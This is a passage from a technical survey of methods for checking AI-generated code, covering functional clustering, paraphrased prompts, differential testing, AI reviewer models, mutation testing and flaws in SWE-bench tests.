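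Ravuri's (2025) MIT master's thesis, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, measures confidence by the size of the largest group of programs that behave alike. A model writes many programs for a task, then a set of test inputs without expected outputs. The system runs every program on every input and groups programs together only if all their outputs match. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, the system returns one program from that group. Otherwise it gives no answer.

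Comparing behaviour assumes that correct programs all behave the same way, while faulty ones go wrong in many different ways. Grouping programs by behaviour keeps the votes for a correct solution together, whereas a vote over text splits them when the code is written differently.

Ravuri tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, with 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each of 219 problems. A randomly chosen program was right 34% of the time, and one from the largest group 49%. At least one of the 100 programs was right on 67% of the problems, so the largest group was often the wrong choice.

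The system did better when it could decline to answer. Ravuri first removed seven problems that accept several different outputs. On the rest, the system solved 36.8% of the problems at one threshold, with 2% of its answers wrong, and 15.6% at a stricter threshold, with no errors. With the seven problems included, the 36.8% falls to 31%. Ravuri chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were wrong, so the error rate on new problems could well be higher.

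The thesis also proves that a small group is unlikely to look large by chance. If a model produces a certain behaviour 30% of the time, that behaviour will make up at least half of a sample of 100 programs less than once in 6,000 samples. But the largest group will still be wrong if the model makes the same mistake most of the time. In one HumanEval task, the program has to sort integers by the sum of their digits, and the expected solution counts the first digit of a negative number as negative. The most common behaviour was wrong until Ravuri added a sentence explaining this rule.

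Kessel and Atkinson compare this kind of grouping with N-version programming, which takes the most common output on each input separately. The two can give different results. Suppose five programs compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

| Input | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 and 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
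| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

No program gives the most common output on all three inputs, and on the last input the most common output is wrong. V4 and V5 form the only group with more than one program, and both are correct. A team that has to merge one whole program has good reason to prefer grouping.

### Rephrasing the task

Another way to get different programs is to change the wording of the task. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, adapt an older technique, metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs satisfy a known relation. For example, sin(x) equals sin(π − x), so an engineer can test a sine function without knowing any of its values. Few programs have such a relation, but Wang and Zhu use one that applies to any task: two prompts with the same meaning should lead to programs with the same behaviour.

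One system had GPT-4 write a program for each HumanEval task, then paraphrase the description and write a program for each paraphrase. The paraphrases kept the function's name, parameters and examples. A fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs automatically, then produced up to 20 inputs chosen to run as much of the original program as possible. If more than half of the paraphrase programs differed from the original on any input, the system reported the original as faulty.

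GPT-4 got 24 of the 164 tasks wrong. With five paraphrases, the system caught 18 of these faulty programs (75%) and wrongly reported 12 of the 140 correct ones (8.6%). When GPT-4 received the same prompt five times, the system caught 58% of the faulty programs, with a false alarm rate of 7.1%. So paraphrasing made the programs more varied in a useful way, much as a higher temperature did for Valentin and colleagues. When one differing program was enough to report a fault, the system caught 83%, but the false alarm rate rose to 22.1%.

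These false alarms are consistent with the theorem, because a disagreement shows only that some program is wrong, while this system always flags the original. One false alarm came from a task much like the list example. The original prompt was to remove all elements that occur more than once, so `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` should become `[1, 3, 4]`. The paraphrases were to remove "duplicate" or "repeating" integers, which most programmers would take to mean keeping one copy of each. The programs written from the paraphrases then outvoted a correct one. A team that rewords a task for its second author runs the same risk.

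### Running two programs side by side

All of these methods need inputs that are valid and varied enough to expose mistakes. A small change to an existing input can be enough. The fault in version C doesn't show up with the tutorial's list, `[1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4]`, but it does when the first two items are swapped: A then returns `[2, 1, 3, 4, 5]`, while C returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The changed inputs still need to follow the specification, however. If a fuzzer turned the numbers into lists, A and B would disagree on an input that the team may never have meant to allow.

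*DIFUZZI* (2026) has a model write the input generator. The model is given one of the programs, some example inputs and, if available, a description of the task. For a program that searches a list, the generator should produce some lists that contain the item and some that don't. The tool then checks that the inputs are valid and runs both programs on 1,000 different inputs, or for 60 seconds. *BACE* (2026) uses a more targeted generator when two programs have behaved alike so far. A model is given both programs and the tests they pass, and writes a generator aimed at cases where they might still differ.

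A model that writes both the code and the inputs may overlook the same case in both. In the shop example, a generator that draws customers only from `RATES` would never expose the patch that gives unknown customers a 100% discount. Valentin and colleagues started from the benchmarks' inputs because they saw a similar risk that a model's code would look better on inputs from the same model. McKeeman adds that settings, command-line options and configuration files are inputs too, though testers often forget them. When he first tested a compiler with randomly chosen options, he found that it couldn't compile its own header files.

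Side effects, the changes a program makes to anything outside itself, can also spoil a comparison. If one program charges a customer's card, the second may find the order already paid. Even a simple function can change the list it receives, so each program needs its own copy:

```python
# Unsafe: first() may change xs before second() sees it
first(xs) == second(xs)

# Safer: each function gets its own copy
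first(deepcopy(xs)) == second(deepcopy(xs))
```

If `first` removes the repeats from `xs` in place, `second` gets a list without repeats, and its result would match even if it did nothing. For larger programs, the team has to start each run in an identical, isolated environment and compare the files and database entries as well as the returned values.

Some programs give different outputs each time they run. *DiffTestGen* (2026) presents a tool that removes incidental details such as timestamps from the outputs, runs each test again, and discards any test whose result changes. This avoids many false alarms, but it can also discard tests that reveal real faults. Python normally changes the hashes of strings each time it starts, so version C may return the same names in a different order on each run. The tool would discard a test that showed this, even though the changing order is the fault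 in C. An engineer can keep the test by setting a fixed hash seed in Python, which makes the order repeatable.

Tests need a time limit because some programs never finish. Valentin and colleagues set theirs at 60 seconds. But a limit can make a slow program look faulty. On a very long list, version B could run out of time while A finishes, even though both would eventually return the same result. Comparing large outputs also takes time. Gulzar and colleagues examined the logs of 2,104 differential tests at Google and found that most took a long time to run, and that much of that time was spent comparing outputs.

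Decimal numbers cause a subtler problem, because computers round them. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6, so two correct programs can give different results just because they add in a different order. McKeeman avoided this by printing only a few significant digits, but two nearly equal numbers can still round to different values. A team can instead accept differences within a set tolerance. If a correct result may be off by 0.01 in either direction, two correct results may be 0.02 apart, so the tolerance has to be twice the error that the specification allows. Tolerances also make grouping ambiguous. With a tolerance of 0.02, an output of 1.00 matches 1.02, and 1.02 matches 1.04, but 1.00 does not match 1.04.

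## The case for having the second model review the change

Running two programs side by side can show that they differ, but not which one is wrong. A reviewer model avoids this problem because it compares the change with the task instead of with another program. In the shop example, a model that reads `RATES.get(customer, 1)` alongside the request to charge unknown customers the full price can see that the 1 is wrong. It can also accept both the fix in `discount` and the fix in `total`, because both meet the request and they don't have to match.

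A review doesn't require a second solution or inputs that expose the fault. A rejection also comes with a reason, so a programmer can go straight to the line in question. The reviewer can mention things that a comparison of outputs leaves out, such as the slow library in three of the Astropy patches. But the reviewer's verdict is a judgement and may be mistaken, whereas anyone can rerun two programs and confirm that their outputs differ.

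### How far AI review has spread

Many teams have already adopted AI review. At the company that He and colleagues followed, AI tools overtook human reviewers within months of the order to double output. Review bots wrote about half of all comments. The median human reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Towards the end of the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review with automatic approval.

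The effect on quality is unclear. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But He and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because they couldn't see which files the fixes touched. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar-sized changes by the same developer.

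*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, agents alone reviewed 23%, and people visibly took part in only 16%. For many of these changes, the realistic alternative to a reviewer model is no review.

### What the reviewer sees and does

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe one review procedure in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They start with a copy of Django, a Python web framework, from before its developers fixed a given issue. They apply the patch under review as a single anonymous commit and put everything in a sealed container. The reviewer receives the text of the issue and a general prompt, and can read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests.

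The researchers withhold anything that would reveal the answer to the reviewer, including the developers' fix, the tests that grade the patch, and the messages of the agent that wrote it. The reviewer also has no internet access, so it can't look up the fix.

The prompt tells the reviewer to reject a patch only if it misses a requirement or has a functional defect that matters. Remarks about style, security, speed or complexity go into the feedback and don't count against the patch. The reviewer then ends with a verdict in a fixed format. For the faulty shop patch, it might look like this:

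```text
verdict:   fail
finding:   total(100, "new customer") returns 0, but the task
           asks for the full price, 100
feedback:  add a test for a customer who is not in RATES
```

A program reads the verdict and blocks the patch if the verdict is "fail". If the format is broken, the program can't read the verdict, and the researchers count the patch as not accepted.

### Ninety patches that passed the tests

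Shen and colleagues used this procedure with Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed the same 90 Django patches at three effort levels, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much a model thinks, writes and uses its tools before it answers.

AI agents wrote the 90 patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and all of them pass the benchmark's tests. The initial labels came from SWE-ABS, which adds stronger tests to the benchmark. Patches that failed those tests counted as wrong. The researchers later rechecked every label against written rules and changed eleven, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

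| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 | 22 s |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 | 39 s |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 | 49 s |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 | 17 s |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 | 19 s |
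| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 | 30 s |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 | 19 s |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 | 28 s |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 | 59 s |

The reviewers rarely rejected a correct patch, but even at the best setting they accepted 45% of the wrong ones. More effort helped every model, though the evidence for Sonnet fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed only one that it had caught at low effort.

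For Opus, nearly all of this gain came between low and medium effort, where each extra wrong patch caught cost $0.41. High effort caught only one more than medium, for an extra $2.30. Haiku at high effort did nearly as well as Opus at medium for about 8% of the price, but 90 patches were too few to tell whether the two are equally good.

At low effort, Opus judged 18 patches without any recorded thinking and accepted all of them, though six were wrong. A reviewer that accepts patches without examining them will rarely reject a correct one, so the low false-rejection rate at this setting isn't evidence of careful review.

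How much a reviewer helps also depends on how many of the incoming patches are wrong. About one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark is wrong, according to SWE-ABS's tests. That would be 100 wrong patches and 500 correct ones out of 600. Opus at high effort would accept about 45 of the wrong patches and 471 of the correct ones at the rates in the table. About 9% of the accepted patches would then be wrong, compared with 17% without a reviewer. The review roughly halves the share of wrong patches for 12 cents a patch, but still lets through a lot of faulty code.

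### Defects the reviewers described and let through

In 146 of the 205 cases where a reviewer rejected a wrong patch, it named the defect that made the patch wrong. Most rejections also included a reproduction, such as an input and the incorrect result. Reviewers described the defect even in 111 of the 290 cases where they accepted a wrong patch.

One possible explanation is that the issue never asked for the behaviour that the test checked. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 compare each issue with the test that the patch failed. It judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The researchers had labelled the other three wrong for reasons other than a failed test. At high effort, the Opus reviewer accepted only one of the 6 patches whose issue required the behaviour, but 17 of the 32 whose issue did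 not.

Without those 32 patches, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches at low effort and 35% at high effort, so the true false-acceptance rate may be lower than the table suggests. Only 23 wrong patches remain, too few to establish that effort made a difference. The sorting is also uncertain, because the model being tested did it after the results were in, and no person checked it.

The false rejections raise a similar doubt, because in 18 of the 27 the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the developers' fix also has. A reviewer that takes the issue literally can be right about the code and still be marked wrong, because the developers' fix is the standard for the labels.

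The study has other weaknesses. All the patches come from one project, and a language model helped write the tests behind the labels. The researchers corrected the labels after seeing the verdicts, which could favour the reviewers. With the original labels, the false-acceptance rates at high effort were higher, between 55% and 58%. Only the Opus part followed a plan registered publicly in advance. Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis code and drafted the paper.

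Two of the three authors are affiliated with Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has a reviewer model check every change. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to promote the tool, so this conflict of interest is a poor reason to doubt the main result.

### Near-correct programs

Earlier models were worse at this. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, collected programs that models had written and that were wrong but passed some weak check, such as a tenth of the tests. They called these programs counterfeits. In one example, the task is to say whether any two strings in a list have the same length. This is a slightly shortened version of the counterfeit:

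```python
def same_length(words):
    for a, b in zip(words, words):
        if len(a) == len(b):
            return True
    return False
```

`zip(words, words)` pairs each string with itself, so the function returns `True` for every non-empty list, even though the code appears to compare different strings.

Gu and colleagues gave several models equal numbers of correct programs and plausible but incorrect ones. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% of the programs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they tended to accept the incorrect ones. GPT-4 judged about 80% correctly and did not show that tendency.

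Another of their experiments suggests why the weaker models failed. When a model had to predict what a counterfeit would return for a given input, it often gave the answer that a correct program would return. It seemed to follow what the code was meant to do instead of what it did. The models in this experiment couldn't run the programs. The Claude 5.5 reviewers could, but at low effort Opus ran no test on 23 of the 90 patches.

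Gu and colleagues found no sign that models are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes, since models judged their own programs about as well as those of other models. That result doesn't rule out blind spots that models share. They also found that a model's success rate at solving a problem was a poor guide to how well it could judge solutions to that problem, so a team can't assume that a good author is a good reviewer.

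### What human reviewers had noticed

Code review also covers more than whether a patch works. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 merged pull requests and used their human reviewers' comments as the standard. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3, on 100 of the pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues the reviewers had raised. GPT-5.2 decided whether a model's comment matched a human one.

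Despite these figures, the models could have missed fewer than 69% of the bugs, because people also comment on design and taste, and two human reviewers would not raise all the same points. Kumar didn't measure how many of the issues a second person would find, but suggests 50% to 70% based on older research. The models' false claims are more worrying. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of the comments were wrong about the code or referred to code that wasn't there.

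All eight models scored lower when Kumar added surrounding code to the prompt, and he suggests that they lost track of which lines had changed. But his prompts contained at most about 2,500 tokens, and the models couldn't look anything up, so his result is weak evidence about a reviewer that can open the files it needs.

### When the reviewer remembers the fix

Withholding the developers' fix works only if the reviewer doesn't already know it. The Django fixes had been public for years, so Shen and colleagues tested whether Opus knew them by giving it the text of each issue, without code or tools, and asking it to write the official fix. Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't already appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all such lines.

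This knowledge didn't make Opus a better reviewer. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on issues whose fix it could reproduce in full, compared with 31% on the others. The gap was similar at low effort and wider at medium. Shen and colleagues also had models look for reviews in which memory of the fix had been decisive. Those reviews accepted 71% of the wrong patches, and the rest accepted 46%.

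A reviewer that remembers the fix may check whether the patch resembles it instead of whether the patch does what the issue asks. Using a reviewer model was supposed to make this comparison with one known solution unnecessary. A wrong patch can look almost the same as the fix but lack one condition. A correct patch that takes a different approach could also, in principle, look wrong, although Opus rejected few correct patches whether or not it drew on its memory.

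The issues that Opus remembered may also have had subtler wrong patches, so Shen and colleagues don't claim that memory caused the extra mistakes. They tested only Opus for this. A team with new, private code has no published fix for the model to remember, so its reviewer may do better or worse than these figures suggest.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

A team can also show a model two patches and ask directly whether they behave the same. Unlike differential testing, this needs no test inputs, but the model has to work out the behaviour by reading the code.

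*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78%. The models did best on pairs that differed only in variable names, and worse when a tool had restructured the code. On programs for graphics chips, o3-mini correctly identified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. A team relying on it would have received many false alarms about patches that only looked different.

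By October 2026, simple versions of this task had become easy for the strongest models. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) made one to five small edits to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping `and` and `or`, and tested whether models could tell if the edited program was equivalent to the original. Qwen3-235B judged over 99% of the pairs correctly when it reasoned before answering, and 88% when it didn't. Mistral-Small-24B reached 95%, but when a pair differed, it identified the edit responsible only 54% of the time. GPT-4.1-nano labelled nearly every pair different, so it was right on 99% of the pairs that differed but only 12% of the equivalent ones.

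A model that scores well on small edits may not do as well when comparing two patches by different authors. According to *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026), models can often infer the answers in existing benchmarks from how similar two programs look. Independent solutions often lack that clue.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested whether a model could tell if two real patches from SWE-bench Verified were equivalent, meaning that they passed and failed the same tests. The model could read the whole project, including the tests, but couldn't run any of it. They chose 170 difficult pairs, including many that looked alike but had different test results, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78% correctly.

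They then made the model fill in a form before answering. The form required it to state what each patch changes, trace every test through both patches, and, if it judged them different, name a test that one passes and the other fails. Accuracy rose to 89%, though the model took almost three times as many steps. On a random sample of 200 patches, half of them wrong, the same method judged 93% correctly by comparing each with the developers' fix. A text similarity score was right for 73%, even with the best threshold for these patches.

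One pair shows what the form added. Django has a function that prints the last two digits of a year, and it went wrong for years before 1000. Two patches tried to fix it, shown here with a shorter name for the year:

```python
# Patch 1: write the year with four digits, keep the last two
return format(year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2: divide by 100, write the remainder with two digits
return '%02d' % (year % 100)
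```

For the year 476, both patches seem to return "76". Without the form, the model judged them equivalent because it took `format` to be Python's built-in function. When the form made it trace the call, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format` there, which expects a date instead of a number, so Patch 1 crashes.

The form didn't prevent every mistake of this kind. In about half of the remaining errors on the difficult pairs, the model called two patches equivalent although only one passed the tests. On the random sample, it sometimes guessed what a library did from the names of its functions. It also sometimes found a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant, much as the Claude 5.5 reviewers described defects and still passed the patch. Finding the crash in patch 1 by reading took a careful search, but running the function once with the year 476 would have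 exposed it.

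## The case for letting tests decide

A programmer who runs Django's year function on the year 476 and checks that the result is "76" has already carried out a test. A test consists of an input and an expected result, and a computer can run the code and compare the results without anyone reading the diff. Here are two tests for the list task:

```python
assert unique([1, 2, 2]) == [1, 2]   # A, B and C pass
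assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]   # A and B pass, C returns [1, 3]
```

Versions A and B share little text, but both pass the two tests because the tests check only results. C fails the second test, which shows that C is wrong, whereas comparing the outputs of two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. In the shop example, the fix in `discount` and the fix in `total` both pass `assert total(100, "new customer") == 100`, while the patch that gives unknown customers a 100% discount fails.

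Other people can reproduce a test's result, because most tests give the same result every time, while a reviewer model may accept a patch on one run and reject it on the next. Tests also stay in the codebase, so they check later changes with almost no extra work.

Choosing the tests is the hard part. Unless a tool can generate them from a general property, such as "the output never contains duplicates", somebody has to pick inputs that expose mistakes and work out the right result for each. The resulting set of tests, called a test suite, accepts wrong changes if it is too weak and rejects correct ones if it is too strict.

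### Measuring how strong a test suite is

Version C would pass if the suite had only the first of the two tests above. Coverage, a common measure of a test suite, is the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. It would not reveal the problem, because C's body is a single line and the first test runs it. Coverage can show that some code never ran, but not that anyone checked what the code did.

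Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures this more directly. An engineer deliberately adds small faults to copies of a working program, and each altered copy is called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. For example, replacing `dict.fromkeys` with `set` in version A produces version C, a mutant that passes the first test and fails the second. If the engineer had only the first test, this mutant would survive, and the engineer could see from it which kind of test was missing.

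Some mutants survive every correct test because they aren't faulty. For example, reordering the shop's independent `tax` and `saving` lines changes the text but not the behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no tool can recognise all such mutants, so even an excellent suite may score below 100%.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses mutants to grade the tests that models write. The better models wrote fewer tests but aimed them at specific gaps and caught more of the faults. So the number of tests is a poor measure of a suite's strength.

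### Wrong patches that pass the benchmark's tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used both coverage and mutants to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then looked for new tests that depended on details of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message, and made them more general. Next, a tool found the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 wrote tests for any of these lines that no test had run.

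In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote mutants of the reference patch that looked plausible and passed the original tests. A majority of three model judgments decided whether each mutant was relevant to the issue and whether it was equivalent to the reference patch. GPT-5 then wrote tests to catch wrong mutants that still passed, and loosened any tests that equivalent mutants failed.

The researchers then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

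Tests aimed at mutants helped much more than tests aimed at coverage. The first new tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers classed 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case and miss others.

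In one Django task, the original test missed a possible fault in 25 patches. The issue asked for Django to pass the PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference patch converts the password with `str()`. The 25 patches don't, but they passed because the original test used only a password that was already a string. A new test with a non-string password rejects them. However, the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a programmer could reasonably object to the new test.

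The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found new tests tied to the reference patch in 53, which they revised or removed. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 10.6% is the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. If rejections on those 53 tasks are excluded, 1,683 rejected patches remain, or 15%.

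Some overly strict tests survived this inspection. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels for their study of reviewer models, they decided that the stronger tests had wrongly rejected 8 of 60 Django patches. Seven of these failed over a detail such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message, and one failed because the test was broken. The stronger tests had also passed 3 of 30 patches that were wrong on an input nobody had tested. Most of the rejections held up, but 19.78% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of the share of passing patches that are wrong.

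### Correct patches that fail

It is easy to write an overly strict test by accident. A programmer who fixed the shop's bug in `discount` might add this one:

```python
assert discount("new customer") == 0
```

The fix in `total` fails the test because `discount` still returns `None`, even though every customer pays the right price. The test checks for one particular solution, which is the same mistake as comparing the patch's text with a reference patch.

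OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

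One task came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and asked for type hints to appear in its diagrams. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A model that put the same logic in a function with another name would fail with an import error before any test ran. Another task came from a change to SymPy that fixed three issues. The description given to the model covers only one, but the tests check all three.

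OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models often failed them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also warns. But the 82 flawed tasks already make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated earlier. Starting from failures also explains why OpenAI found mostly strict tests, because weak tests let patches through and are unlikely to turn up that way. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed and found weak tests.

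Strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of them, in Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. A model that worked only from the description could write a reasonable fix and still fail the tests.

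In February, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the real number may be higher.

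This second audit also looked for weak tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. Weak tests are probably more common than that, since a person reading a test will notice an odd function name more easily than a missing input. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

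### What maintainers want beyond passing tests

A project's maintainers, who decide what to merge, might still reject a patch that passes every fair test of the requested behaviour. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted the library to leave out certain extra fields when it saves data. The first version worked, but it changed a public format that other programs relied on. A reviewer asked for a new optional parameter instead, and the contributor switched to that design.

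The researchers collected requirements like this from real code reviews and built 303 tasks around them across 75 Python projects. Each task has a functional test, which checks that the patch fixes the bug, and a constraint test, which checks that it meets the reviewer's requirement. To show that the two are separate, each task includes one patch that passes only the functional test and another that passes both.

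Four models attempted every task with prompts that stated the extra requirement. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) failed the constraint tests. GPT-5.5 did best, with 227 patches that fixed the bug, 160 of which also met the requirement. Only 55% of its working patches met the requirement when the prompts left it out, compared with 70% when they included it. The other three models' bug-fix rates were 3 to 10 percentage points lower when they had the extra requirement to meet, though each model made only one attempt per task.

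One constraint test checks that when a program tries to save a table with an unsupported data type, the error message names that type. The test is fair because the prompt includes this as an extra requirement. Without that requirement, it would be the kind of strict test that OpenAI criticised. Judging whether a test is too strict therefore requires reading the specification as well as the test.

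The 34% doesn't measure how often agents break such requirements in ordinary work. A model planted the bugs and adapted the requirements from reviews of other projects, and He, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could break the requirement.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives more direct evidence. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

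That figure shows how much such decisions vary, so METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate it could expect for a model's patches. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the issue, or broke other code, which the project's wider test suite might have caught.

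The models were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they could not revise a patch after a review as a human contributor can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. However, METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers not to expect new tests.

METR also looked for correct patches that the benchmark had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches across 27 issues and would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. This suggests that strict tests are less of a problem on typical tasks than on the difficult ones OpenAI examined. But 27 issues are too few to rule out a much higher rate, and maintainers may reject a working patch for its style.

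### When a model writes the tests

Most new tasks don't come with tests, so a team may ask a model to write them. The danger is that the same misreading of the task enters both the code and the tests. Suppose a model believes that the list task calls for the numbers in ascending order:

```python
def unique(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3]
```

This program passes its own test, while the correct versions A and B fail it.

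The danger is greater when the model can see the code it is testing. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gave models faulty programs and had them write tests. On average, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. Many passed on the faulty program and failed on the corrected one, because they treated the faulty output as the expected one. Models that reason before answering wrote more of these misleading tests than other models did.

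Measures of a test suite's strength can fail in the same situation. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a suite's coverage predicts moderately well how many bugs it finds if the model wrote the tests from correct code, but poorly if the model wrote them from faulty code, since a test can run a faulty line and treat its wrong result as the expected one. A team checking a new patch doesn't know whether the code is correct, so it can't tell which case applies.

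An agent may also act on its own bad tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong expected result can misdirect a repair. In the list example, an agent that wrongly tests for sorted output might change version A to produce it.

It therefore makes sense to have a second model write tests from the task description without seeing the first model's diff, though this removes only one source of error. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the researchers supplied inputs that trigger the faults and a description of the right behaviour. The description may also be wrong. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct one still takes a person,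 and warns against treating a passing suite as proof.

### Programs and tests that support each other

Kessel and Atkinson's idea of running many programs against many tests needs a way to score the results. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a simple one. A model writes many programs for a task, then writes many tests from the task description alone. Every program runs on every test, and programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. The group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass.

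Their example is a function that returns the square of a number, with three programs and five tests. These programs and tests fit the counts they give:

| Test | `x * x` | `x ** 2` | `x * 2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `square(3) == 9` | pass | pass | fail |
| `square(2) == 4` | pass | pass | pass |
| `square(0) == 0` | pass | pass | pass |
| `square(3) == 6` | fail | fail | pass |
| `square(1) == 2` | fail | fail | pass |

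The doubling program passes four tests, more than either correct program, because two of the tests contain the same mistake. But it is alone in its group, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The two correct programs share a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the system picks one of them.

The method assumes that the model writes programs and tests independently of each other, and that wrong programs rarely agree. If the model had written the doubling program twice, that group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and won. If the model misreads the task the same way in both the programs and the tests, both numbers in the product go up.

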